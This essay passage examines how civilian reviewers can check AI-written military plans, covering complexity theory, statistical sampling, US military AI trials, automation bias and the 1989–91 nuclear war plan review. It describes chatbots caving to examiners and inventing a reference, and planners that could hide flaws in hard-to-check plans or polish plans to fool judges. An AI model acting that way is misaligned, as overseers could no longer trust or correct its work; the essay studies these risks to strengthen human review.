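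Finding such a plan is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP calculation. As far as anyone knows, making a plan is harder than checking one, because the planner has to search as well as check. But a reviewer gains little from this, because exact checking is also too hard when there are many conditions.

Checking a plan is hard when the world has a short description but an enormous number of possible situations, as a war does. Chance alone doesn't make it hard. If the world is small enough to list every possible situation, a computer can quickly get the exact answer by following the probabilities from one step to the next.

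### Loops and loose ordering

When a plan repeats steps until something happens, such as an order to keep ships on patrol until the neighbor withdraws, checking it is in theory as hard as finding it. Littman and colleagues list both problems as PSPACE-complete, even when nothing depends on chance. Checking is hard because even a one-line plan can lead through an enormous number of situations before it stops, if it ever does.

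The proof uses a world that offers only one action, so the only plan worth considering is to repeat that action. All the difficulty lies in finding out whether the repetition ever reaches the goal. In the worst case, neither checking a plan nor finding one belongs to an easier complexity class than the other, though one can still take longer than the other.

In one of their cases, checking is probably harder than making. Some plans list the steps but leave part of the order open, as a staff might when ten supply runs can happen in any sequence. Ten runs have 3,628,800 possible orders. Suppose the reviewer wants the average chance of success over all the orders. In a world small enough to list every situation, finding a good plan of this kind is NP-complete, but checking one is PP-complete. The planner can avoid the averaging by choosing a plan with a fixed order, which is quick to evaluate,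 but the reviewer has to evaluate whatever plan it is given. Wentworth made the same point with his halting programs.

### Plans built from smaller tasks

Military plans are hierarchical. "Land the brigade" breaks down into loading, sailing and unloading, and each of those into orders for particular units. Besides checking that the steps reach the goal, a reviewer may want to check that the detailed schedule carries out the higher-level plan. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) proves that this second check can be NP-complete even when each unit has a list of tasks in a fixed order, there are only two kinds of task, and no task has preconditions.

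Suppose two battalions share a crane. The first has to load, unload and load again, while the second has to load twice and then unload. The port's schedule is "load, unload, unload, load, load, load." The first "unload" must belong to the first battalion, so the second would have to belong to the second battalion, which hasn't loaded twice yet, and the schedule doesn't carry out the orders. An official can check this by hand for two battalions, but with many there may be a huge number of ways to divide the entries among them.

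The difficulty disappears if the planner writes the battalion's name beside each entry, because the official can then check each battalion's list separately. An AI planner should be able to add these labels with almost no extra effort, since it already had to decide who would do what when it wrote the schedule. Brand and colleagues also showed that the check stays manageable without labels if the number of parallel lists is fixed. For six ships with ten tasks each, a computer has to track at most 11⁶ = 1,771,561 combinations of progress, which is easy.

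### An enemy who reacts

An enemy's leaders will try to choose whatever harms the plan most. Littman and colleagues proved a similar result, though they didn't study enemies. If a plan leaves the order of its steps open and the reviewer wants it to succeed even in the worst order, checking it is co-NP^PP-complete. For problems in co-NP, a "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, while a "yes" may not. co-NP^PP replaces that quick check with a PP calculation. A critic can show that the plan is too risky by naming one bad order and working out its odds, but a defender has to show that there are no bad orders.

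The same imbalance applies to an enemy's replies, and an enemy can also watch one step before choosing how to answer it. If the neighbor has four possible replies at each of ten points in the island plan, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of replies. An official who checked a million of them without finding a failure would still have 48,576 left to check, and the plan could fail against any one of those.

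The table shows results for plans of limited length in worlds that a planner describes as a list of conditions. The last row comes from Brand and colleagues, and the other rows come from Littman and colleagues.

| Kind of plan | Checking a given plan | Finding a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps in a predictable world | Quick (in P) | NP-complete |
| Fixed or branching steps, with chance | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
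| Steps in a loose order, with chance, judged by the worst order | co-NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Steps that repeat until something happens | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Many units' task lists merged into one unlabeled schedule | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A reviewer can use the table to decide what form of plan to demand, such as one with a fixed order and labels on every task. Changing "patrol until the neighbor withdraws" to "patrol for 30 days, then return for a decision" would remove the open-ended loop.

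Such demands can make the plan worse. In the sand castle example, the fixed plan succeeds with probability 0.4375. A plan that digs up to three times, but stops digging once there is a moat, succeeds with probability of about 0.469 and takes fewer actions on average. A plan that keeps trying until the castle stands is certain to succeed eventually, but this kind of plan is the hardest to check.

### The island plan with 20 conditions

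Suppose the official lists 20 yes-or-no conditions that could affect the landing. Six are whether each of the six ships is seaworthy. Six are whether each of the two ports is open, has working cranes and has a pilot available. Three are whether there is a storm on each of the three days at sea. The last five are whether the refueling stop has fuel, the escort arrives on time, the radio link works, the island's government still permits the landing, and the neighbor's submarines stay in port.

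Each condition doubles the number of cases, so 20 conditions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. The official can still walk through any one of them as before. Checking all of them at one minute per case, eight hours a day, would take 2,185 working days, or almost nine years. A computer checking 1,000 cases a second would finish in under 18 minutes. With 40 conditions, the same computer would need about 35 years.

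If the plan needed all 20 conditions to be favorable and they were independent, the official could find its chance of success by multiplying the 20 probabilities. At 0.99 each, that gives about 0.82. But fallbacks make the calculation harder. If the cranes fail at the first port, the ships can divert to the second, unless that port has no pilot, and a long diversion might use up fuel that the refueling stop was supposed to replace. The plan still works under some combinations of failures and not others, and a checker who wants the exact probability may have to go through them all.

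### What random trials can show

A reviewer who will settle for an estimate can avoid most of this work. A computer sets each of the 20 conditions at random, using the probabilities in the plan, then simulates the plan and records whether it succeeds. After many runs, the share of successes is close to the plan's true success rate in the model.

The number of runs needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. If a computer makes n independent runs, the chance that the observed share differs from the true rate by d or more is at most 2e^(−2nd²). To be within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the reviewer sets d = 0.05 and requires this limit to be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives

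n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738.

About 740 runs are therefore enough. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 385, but Hoeffding's figure holds for every success rate without approximation.) The formula doesn't include the number of conditions, so 740 runs would also be enough for a plan with 2,000 conditions, although each run would take longer.

A reviewer can regain much of the advantage over the planner by using random trials to estimate a plan's success rate. PP-completeness applies to deciding exactly whether that rate is above a threshold, which is hardest when the rate is extremely close to it. A minister deciding on a landing rarely cares whether the rate is 0.8001 or 0.7999. Accepting estimates doesn't make finding a plan easier in the same way. In a predictable world, every fixed plan succeeds with probability 0 or 1, so an estimate within 5 percentage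 points is as good as the exact answer, and the planner still has to search.

But a margin of 5 points is too wide to check the planner's claim that the island plan has a 0.01 chance of failure. The 740 runs couldn't reliably distinguish that from 0.04. Because d is squared in the formula, an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 74,000.

Rare conditions are also expensive to find. Suppose that one time in 10,000 the harbor's only pilot is ill on the day of arrival, and that the plan fails when this happens. The chance that n runs all miss the condition is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once, this must fall to 0.05, so

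n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

It would take about 30,000 runs to meet the condition once. The 740 runs that were enough for the overall estimate would have only a 7 percent chance of including it.

One condition this rare adds little risk, but a long plan may depend on a hundred of them. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 percent, which is as large as the total risk of failure that the planner stated. A reviewer who suspects a particular condition doesn't need 30,000 runs, because the computer can set that condition and run through the plan once. Large numbers of random runs are useful mainly for finding problems that nobody suspected.

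Random trials are a poor guide to what an enemy will do. Suppose the landing fails whenever the escort is late and the cranes at both ports are broken. Random trials might produce that combination once in a million runs, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can delay the escort and sabotage the cranes. The reviewer therefore has to look for the enemy's most damaging response instead of the average one.

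### What the theory leaves out

These results concern the hardest problems of each kind, and real plans may be much easier. Bylander found restricted versions of planning that a computer can always solve quickly, including one that covers a slightly modified form of the block-stacking puzzles common in AI research. Debnath and colleagues tested a decades-old shortcut that ignores everything actions undo. It ranked test problems by the length of their shortest plan with an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The problems were small enough for an exhaustive search to solve, so the result may not apply to a military campaign, but it shows that a problem's difficulty can be predicted without fully solving it.

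In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ even though existing programs work fine on the problems people care about. Beliefs about the worst case can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic NP-complete problem in logic. The algorithm that disproved it also counts solutions, as PP problems require. But it doesn't speed up every problem in NP, and Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that it will never beat the methods programmers already use.

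Worst cases matter more when the planner chooses which plan the reviewer sees. A planner could try to hide a flaw by submitting a hard-to-check plan, with loops and loose ordering, even if most plans for the same mission were easy to check. This is another reason for reviewers to insist on a simple form.

The complexity classes also don't measure how hard a plan is for a particular reader to understand. Debnath and colleagues gave a language model block-stacking problems, gradually replaced the names of the conditions with unfamiliar ones, and changed nothing else. The share of the model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5 percent to 40 percent. Renaming doesn't affect a program that replays a plan step by step, so officials who want an AI system to check a schedule should have it run such a program instead of asking it whether the schedule works.

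A more serious limitation is that every result depends on the checker having a correct description of the world. Before replaying the plans, Debnath and colleagues rebuilt the rules of each test world without reusing the code that had produced the plans' labels. A ministry could take a similar precaution by having its own engineers describe the ports. But war, unlike block-stacking, has no complete set of rules, and the models that predict combat losses can also be wrong.

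If each port's true chance of being open is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the island plan's chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, nine times the planner's figure. A computer that draws its conditions from the planner's numbers will still estimate about 0.01, and more runs will only make that wrong estimate more precise. None of the runs will show the brigade running out of drinking water either, because the official's list of 20 conditions doesn't include the island's wells.

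## What human judges find when they read plans written by AI

Since 2025, American military schools and experiment centers have run several trials in which people judged work by AI planners. The trials tested parts of a planner's job, such as choosing weapons, describing the problem and defending a strategy aloud, but none covered a whole war plan.

### Fast options with subtle errors

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force held DASH-2, the second in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Teams from six companies and one from the Air Force had two weeks to write software that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about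 400 times the human rate.

Some of the software's options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. To a lay reader, that option looks like any other pairing of a weapon with a target. As with the shallow channel in the island plan, an official could easily confirm the problem once someone pointed it out.

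The Air Force's own account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and adds that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true, since human staffs also propose things that don't work, but Henley doesn't report a human score to compare with the software's.

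The volume of options may be a bigger problem for reviewers than the error rate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. If 70 percent were valid, each tool produced more than 1,800 invalid solutions, and a person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output.

### The 97 percent result

DASH-3, held that September, involved broader problems, such as moving aircraft whose home base was damaged or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the Air Force rated 97 percent of the best system's options viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options passed.

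Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved other services' equipment. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers deliberately put the participants under stress, gave them an hour, and used unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally worked with. The company with the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The experiment therefore compared the best of several machines, using carefully prepared data, with people working outside their specialties.

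These caveats mostly concern the 48 percent, but a reviewer has more reason to care whether the 97 percent is right. Neither account says who scored the options, what rules they used or whether they knew which options came from a machine. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organizers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. The general gave cloud as an example of what had gone wrong in DASH-2, and a high score in a trial with little weather doesn't show that the software could now allow for cloud.

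Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 13 would be correct only 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³).

### Grading against a human staff

At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, 14 students did a mission analysis by hand in about five hours. Two other students used AI agents and finished in two hours, including an hour to set up the agents. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) reports that the AI brief was 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The AI brief had a clearer mission statement than the human one, but it lacked a risk assessment because of a gap in the two students' instructions to the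 agents.

The time saving is large, about 4 person-hours against 70. But Weist and Kepley don't say who assigned the ratings, and the scale defined 100 percent as an exact match with the human product. On that scale, a brief would lose marks for every improvement on the students' version. Judges of superhuman plans need a standard other than similarity to what a staff would have written.

Researchers at Scale AI, the contractor whose e-book makes the speed claim about Thunderforge, used a different standard in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). They had experts invent ten crises, each described in 10 to 12 documents, and write 1,257 pass-or-fail items covering what a good mission analysis should contain and some specific mistakes it should avoid. An AI judge graded the work of 20 models against these items. The best model passed 62 percent of them.

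About 60 percent of the missed requirements were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 percent involved a wrong or unsupported statement. A reviewer checking these briefs for false sentences would therefore miss most of the problems. In one crisis, American forces had to protect civilians in Cuba, and a table in the documents named seven partner governments. One model's brief cited the table three times but referred only to "willing regional partners." The phrase reads well, but a staff couldn't plan from it without knowing whose ports and airfields were available.

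The models did best on requirements the documents stated outright, meeting 58 percent of them, and worst on those they had to infer, meeting 33 percent. They were good at listing constraints but poor at anticipating the decisions the commander would face later and the information needed to make them. They also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact.

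To test the AI judge, four qualified military planners separately graded the same 190 items, drawn from ten briefs. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two graders who each fail 60 percent of items, that means agreeing about 72 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent by chance. The planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. They agreed even less on whether a brief had made one of the listed mistakes, partly because the wording of those items confused them.

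That is modest agreement for experts who had a written pass condition for every item. An official who asks one colonel whether a brief is sound could easily get a different answer from another. The trial suggests that experts could catch omissions by writing down what a plan must cover before anyone sees it, much like the answer key in Wei's discussion of verification. But such a list contains only what the experts thought of, and a superhuman planner might see that the crisis depended on something else. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had no briefs written by people, so nobody knows whether a human staff would beat 62 percent.

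### Questioning the planner

Reviewers can also question the planner. The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, examines its students orally, and in February and March 2026 three faculty panels gave the same examination to four chatbots. Students answer broad questions on strategy, then defend their answers against follow-up questions that the examiners improvise. The panels questioned the chatbots in sessions of 15 minutes to an hour and graded them on how well they integrated ideas from the courses, thought strategically and communicated.

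*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all passed. Claude averaged an A, and the other three each averaged a B+. The developers of all four have since released newer models.

The examiners caught mistakes that few civilians would have noticed. ChatGPT wrote that the Pentagon still uses an outdated process for setting equipment requirements, and it made up a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini gave the wrong name for the concept that guides how the services fight together.

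The panels also found that all four systems tended to give way when challenged, as some students do. Claude agreed at once when told that it had made a planning error, and Grok did the same when examiners said its answers were too operational. If a planner concedes whenever someone objects, a reviewer can't tell from the concession whether the objection was right. If an official wrongly insisted that the island's second port was too shallow, the system might agree and make the plan worse.

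These grades are weaker evidence than they seem. There were only eight examiners, and all knew they were questioning a machine. Their comments ranged from "among the best students I've seen in five years" to "barely passing." One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range but in a survey afterwards predicted grades from below average to failing. Boyce and colleagues themselves say the examination measures knowledge of strategy, not the judgment an officer needs to act on it.

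### Choices that no check can settle

A plan can pass every factual check without settling which objective matters most. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, used language models with his colleagues in live campaign planning. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes plans with evenly weighted objectives, balanced lines of effort and long lists of tasks. They were coherent and easy to defend, but their orderly structure could hide the fact that nobody had chosen a main objective.

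The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. When the planners asked the models to define its roles and missions, every answer was tidy but failed somewhere, usually because it ranked one role above another. More data or better prompts didn't help. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities, instead of a single neat scheme.

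The island plan could have the same problem. Suppose it lists "deter the neighbor" and "avoid provoking the neighbor" as equal goals, each with its own table of tasks. The ships, ports and timetable may be right, but the brigade's commander still won't know whether to put artillery on the beach that faces the neighbor. Someone has to decide which goal takes priority, and no survey or simulation can show that the decision was correct.

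Denzel's evidence is one practitioner's experience, without scores or a comparison group. His account also shows that AI can help, because the planners found the conflict by generating several schemes with little effort and looking at where each one failed. He recommends that staffs show commanders these failures along with the plan. A reviewer can at least check whether a plan states that there is a choice to make. For example, *MA-Bench* required the brief to bring out the tension between protecting Cuban civilians now and a possible later operation to change the regime.

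This is partly good news for a civilian official, because the choice between deterrence and caution is political. But the official has to notice that the plan has left that choice open.

### Readers without military training

The judges of these plans and answers were officers, officer students, faculty or professional planners, as far as the accounts identify them. There seems to be no published trial in which civilians without military training reviewed AI-written war plans. The closest evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies.

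*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had at most ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was sometimes wrong.

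In the easier rounds, participants could see the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

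Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they heard that testing was still under way, but this information made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs. If lay officials respond as the public did, a warning that a planning system is poorly tested may not make them read its plans more carefully.

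Both groups also kept their own answer after correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues note that this measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Still, a lay reviewer might reject good plans as well as accept bad ones.

Identifying an aircraft is very different from reading a plan. Participants could check the advice against a picture, but an official often has nothing comparable to look at and so could be more tempted to defer. But an official has longer than ten seconds and can ask for help. The public sample dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took the test in 2025, so some of the difference between the groups may come from when they were tested.

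A better planner could make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from relying too much on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 50 sound plans in a row, a reviewer would find it hard to stay alert to mistakes in the next one.

### The time left for review

As machines plan faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total planning time, and the temptation to shorten it grows. The US Army tested a planning tool called COA-GPT at a large exercise in California in July 2026. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the tool is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no figures on the plans' quality. Oliverio's *AI military targeting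 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that rely on AI, because the technology also shortens the time in which anyone can intervene.

The AI team at the staff college finished three hours before the human staff. A commander could spend those hours checking the plan for omissions, such as the missing risk assessment, or could use them to move earlier. In a war, moving earlier will often look better because the enemy is also hurrying. Governments that want the time saved by faster planning to go to review would have to set a minimum review period in advance.

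### What an imperfect judge is worth

Even a judge who is often wrong can improve a decision by choosing among several plans. Suppose a planner produces N plans, and a reviewer scores each one and picks the highest. True quality and score are both measured in standard deviations from their averages and are assumed to follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. An r of 1 means the scores track quality perfectly, and 0 means they are useless.

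The quality of any plan can then be written as

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e stands for everything about the plan that the score misses. It averages zero and is independent of the score. Because the reviewer chooses by score alone, e still averages zero in the chosen plan. The expected quality of the choice is therefore r times the expected highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this result and confirm it in simulations.

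The highest of three scores averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. Multiplying either figure by r gives the expected gain over picking a plan at random.

| Plans to choose from | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

A mediocre judge choosing from ten plans does about as well as an excellent judge choosing from three, and with 100 plans the mediocre judge does much better. That is encouraging for civilian reviewers, since AI can produce extra plans quickly, but people still need time to read them. Spending five minutes on each of 100 plans takes more than eight hours, and in that time a reviewer could spend nearly three hours on each of three plans.

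The gain is an average, so with r at 0.5 and 100 plans, there is still about an 8 percent chance that the chosen plan is worse than the planner's average one. The gain also depends on how much the plans differ. If all 100 are small variations on the same landing, choosing the best one improves quality very little, and if none of them provides enough drinking water, the chosen plan won't either. Nobody seems to have measured r for officers or officials reading military plans.

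The formula stops working when the planner shapes its plans to please the judge. Suppose the score depends equally on a plan's quality and its polish, meaning its confident tone, neat tables and reassuring casualty estimates:

score = (quality + polish) / √2.

If quality and polish are unrelated in ordinary plans, r is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Suppose the planner then gains 3 units of polish by giving up 1 unit of quality. The score rises by 2/√2, or about 1.41, so the formula would predict that quality rose by 0.71 × 1.41, or about 1, but it fell by 1. The term e no longer averages zero because the planner has been looking for plans whose scores are too high.

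Reddy M and Karmakar observed this with short computer programs, which they could run to measure true quality. Their judge was a simple statistical model that scored programs on surface features. As the judge chose from more candidates, the true quality of its choices rose until there were about 512, then fell almost to the level of a random pick when there were 2,048. The judge's own scores kept rising throughout. In a larger test, quality leveled off instead of falling, but a judge whose scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality achieved only 32 percent of a perfect judge's result, compared with the 50 percent the formula predicts. The formula can also underestimate a judge. Language models that scored programs without running them had a correlation of only 0.12 with true quality, yet achieved 74 percent of a perfect judge's result because they were good at recognizing the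 best candidates.

No program in the 512-candidate test was trying to deceive anyone. Choosing the top score from a large enough pool will by itself find the cases where the judge is most mistaken, so even an honest planner that submits only its highest-scoring draft will tend to submit one that looks better than it is.

When a search program altered its candidates step by step to raise their scores, a judge that was never retrained kept overrating them. Regularly running some of those candidates and retraining the judge on the results removed nearly all of the overrating. A defense ministry could do something similar by picking the plans its reviewers liked best, rehearsing the parts it can, such as loading and unloading, and showing the reviewers where they were wrong.

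## Testing the assumptions a plan states

An official who can't judge the island plan as a whole can still test its stated assumptions. Reading them takes no military training, and somebody outside the planning staff probably knows whether the ones about the ports are true.

### Five steps

The reviewer first lists the plan's assumptions. The plan will have a section for them, but it may present others as facts. US doctrine reserves the word "fact" for information known to be true, such as verified troop positions, as Marshall notes in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011). A channel depth from a 20-year-old chart doesn't meet that standard, so the reviewer lists it as an assumption.

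Next the reviewer supposes each assumption false, asks what would have to change, and marks the assumptions whose failure would make the plan fail. If the first port's chance of being open is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the risk of finding both ports closed rises from 1 percent to 2, and the ships still sail. But if a brigade won't deter the neighbor, there is no reason to send it, so the reviewer marks that assumption.

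The third step is to trace each marked assumption to its evidence. The 0.9 might come from ten years of harbor records, from an older plan that gave no source, or from an officer's guess. The official asks for the document, its date and its author, and follows the sources back to an observation or somebody's opinion. An opinion may be good enough, but the planner should label it as one.

Then the official asks an independent source, one that didn't get its information from the planner and gains nothing if the plan goes ahead. For example, the official could ask the harbor authority about port closures. A second intelligence agency doesn't qualify if it relies on the same informant as the first.

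Finally, the reviewer and the planner agree, before anyone looks at the evidence, on what would show the assumption false. For the channel's depth, that would be a sounding of less than 11 meters. The 0.9 probability that the port is open on a given day is harder to refute, since one closed day is compatible with it. They might agree to check the port's log for 30 days of the same season last year. If the figure is right, the port should have closed on about three of those days, and the chance of eight or more closures is below 1 percent if the days are independent. But storms last several days, so closures cluster, and a fair reviewer would check several seasons before calling the figure wrong. For deterrence, they might agree that the assumption is false if the neighbor calls up reservists in the week after the government announces the landing. If the planner can't name anything that would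 count against an assumption, no evidence gathered before the landing can support it.

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a more formal version from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. It has five steps. Planners first identify the assumptions in an existing plan, then pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them fail. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are warning signs, then shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In the island plan, a signpost could be a strike vote by the dockworkers, a shaping action could be a contract with them, and a hedging action could be putting army crane operators on the first ship. The method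 deals with uncertainty, and Dewar says explicitly that it isn't driven by how likely a plan is to succeed, so a plan can go through all five steps and still be a poor one.

How much of this work an untrained official can do varies from step to step.

| Step | What a lay official can do alone | What takes access or expertise |
|---|---|---|
| List the assumptions | Copy out the stated ones and query doubtful "facts" | Reading classified annexes and databases |
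| Mark those that would sink the plan | Ask what the planner would do if each were false | Judging whether the fallback would work |
| Trace the evidence | Ask for the source, date and author of each figure | Reading intelligence reports and knowing how far to trust them |
| Ask an independent source | Call a harbor authority or an embassy | Getting a second intelligence agency's view, or records of ships and stocks |
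| Name the event that would show it false | Insist on one, in writing, with a date | Choosing an event that somebody can observe in time |

The work in the middle column takes time and persistence. For most items in the last column, the official needs someone senior enough to make the planners share their files.

### The US nuclear war plan, 1989 to 1991

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the American plan for strategic nuclear war. Officers of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff wrote it in Omaha, Nebraska, at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

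GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, describes how civilian guidance reached these officers. The President gave broad directions. The Secretary of Defense turned them into fewer than 20 pages of guidance, which barred planners from making certain assumptions, such as perfect communications. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, expanded this into about 250 pages for the targeting staff to work from. A few civilians heard a summary of the finished plan and checked that it complied with the guidance.

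The auditors had to take much of this on trust because they had no access to the policy documents or the details of the plan. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) reports that presidents from the 1960s to the 1980s tried to get plans that gave them more choices, but that civilians did not scrutinize the staff who wrote the plans.

Dick Cheney, who became Secretary of Defense in 1989, asked a general from Strategic Air Command a question about the plan, and the general couldn't answer it. *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* (2022) reports that Cheney then sent Franklin Miller, a civilian official, to Omaha to review the plan, and told the officers there that Miller had authority to look at everything.

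Miller and his colleague Gil Klinger needed more than authority, according to Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!*, which condenses Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb*. They needed the database of targets and the Blue Book, a thick manual with the formulas and premises that the targeting staff used to match weapons to targets. They got the Blue Book by luck, from a lieutenant colonel on loan from that staff, whom some suspected of being there to keep an eye on Miller. They also needed analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, who knew what the targets were worth. One analyst told Klinger that they had been waiting for him for a long time.

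Some of the findings took only a map and arithmetic. Klinger drew a circle with a 50-mile radius around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed at targets inside it. The plan assigned 17 weapons to the area around a Soviet airfield in the Arctic that was unusable for more than half the year.

Other findings came from comparing the plan with the guidance. Since 1962, every defense secretary had ordered an option that spared cities. The planners' version exempted only 24 urban areas. The planners also wrote their own definition of an urban area, the circle in which 95 percent of the residents lived, so weapons could still hit the factories and government buildings outside that circle. The plan complied with the guidance only under this definition.

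Miller found a flaw in the limited options by asking an independent source one question. He asked the intelligence agency how many incoming missiles Soviet radar could tell apart, and the answer was 200. The smallest "limited" attack in the plan would have launched nearly 1,000, which Soviet officers would have taken for an all-out attack. Klinger also found flaws by asking the agency about railways. The staff had assigned 725 weapons to the Soviet transport network, choosing rail yards above a certain capacity and rail bridges above a certain length. The agency's logistics specialists told him that these thresholds were arbitrary. The Soviet military didn't use some of the large yards and long bridges, and the plan left out road bridges.

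Cautious assumptions about how well the weapons would perform further raised the number of weapons required. The chance that one weapon does the required damage is the chance that it arrives and detonates, multiplied by the chance that it then destroys enough. A planner who must be 95 percent sure of that damage needs four weapons if each has a 0.6 chance of doing it, because three give only 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, but needs just two if each has a 0.8 chance. GAO noted that planners tended to make conservative estimates because they wanted to be certain of meeting their objectives.

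Miller and Klinger eventually learned that the targeting staff had never worked out how many weapons the country needed. A 1960 rule prohibited this because the Navy had feared that the Air Force would use the plan to control the Navy's budget. The staff instead aimed the weapons it had at the targets on its list. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* quotes a former head of Strategic Air Command telling senators, "I need 10,000 weapons because I have 10,000 targets." Everyone who had treated the plan as a measure of need had relied on a false assumption, and most officers on the Pentagon's own Joint Staff hadn't known that the need was never calculated.

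By Kaplan's count, the review cut the requirement from about 12,000 strategic weapons to 5,888, or by 51 percent. A memoir by General Lee Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command near the end of the review, is cited in *Rethinking Nuclear Policy* for the same final figure but a starting point of 10,000, which makes the cut 41 percent. Further cuts, including the removal of targets in Eastern Europe, brought the requirement down to 3,500.

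The end of the Cold War explains part of this, but probably not most of it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the number of targets had fallen by more than a third since 1989. About 10 percent of the targets disappeared with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe. The rest of the cut came because officials reread the presidential guidance more realistically and counted effects such as fallout, where planners had counted only blast. Still, the easing of tensions made everyone more willing to cut. An earlier Los Angeles Times report, *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, also credits shrinking budgets and a coming arms treaty. It quotes a former senior military official who said that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review. In a 2000 interview quoted by The Cipher Brief, Cheney said the excess built up because "we just added stuff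 over the years" and never went back to look.

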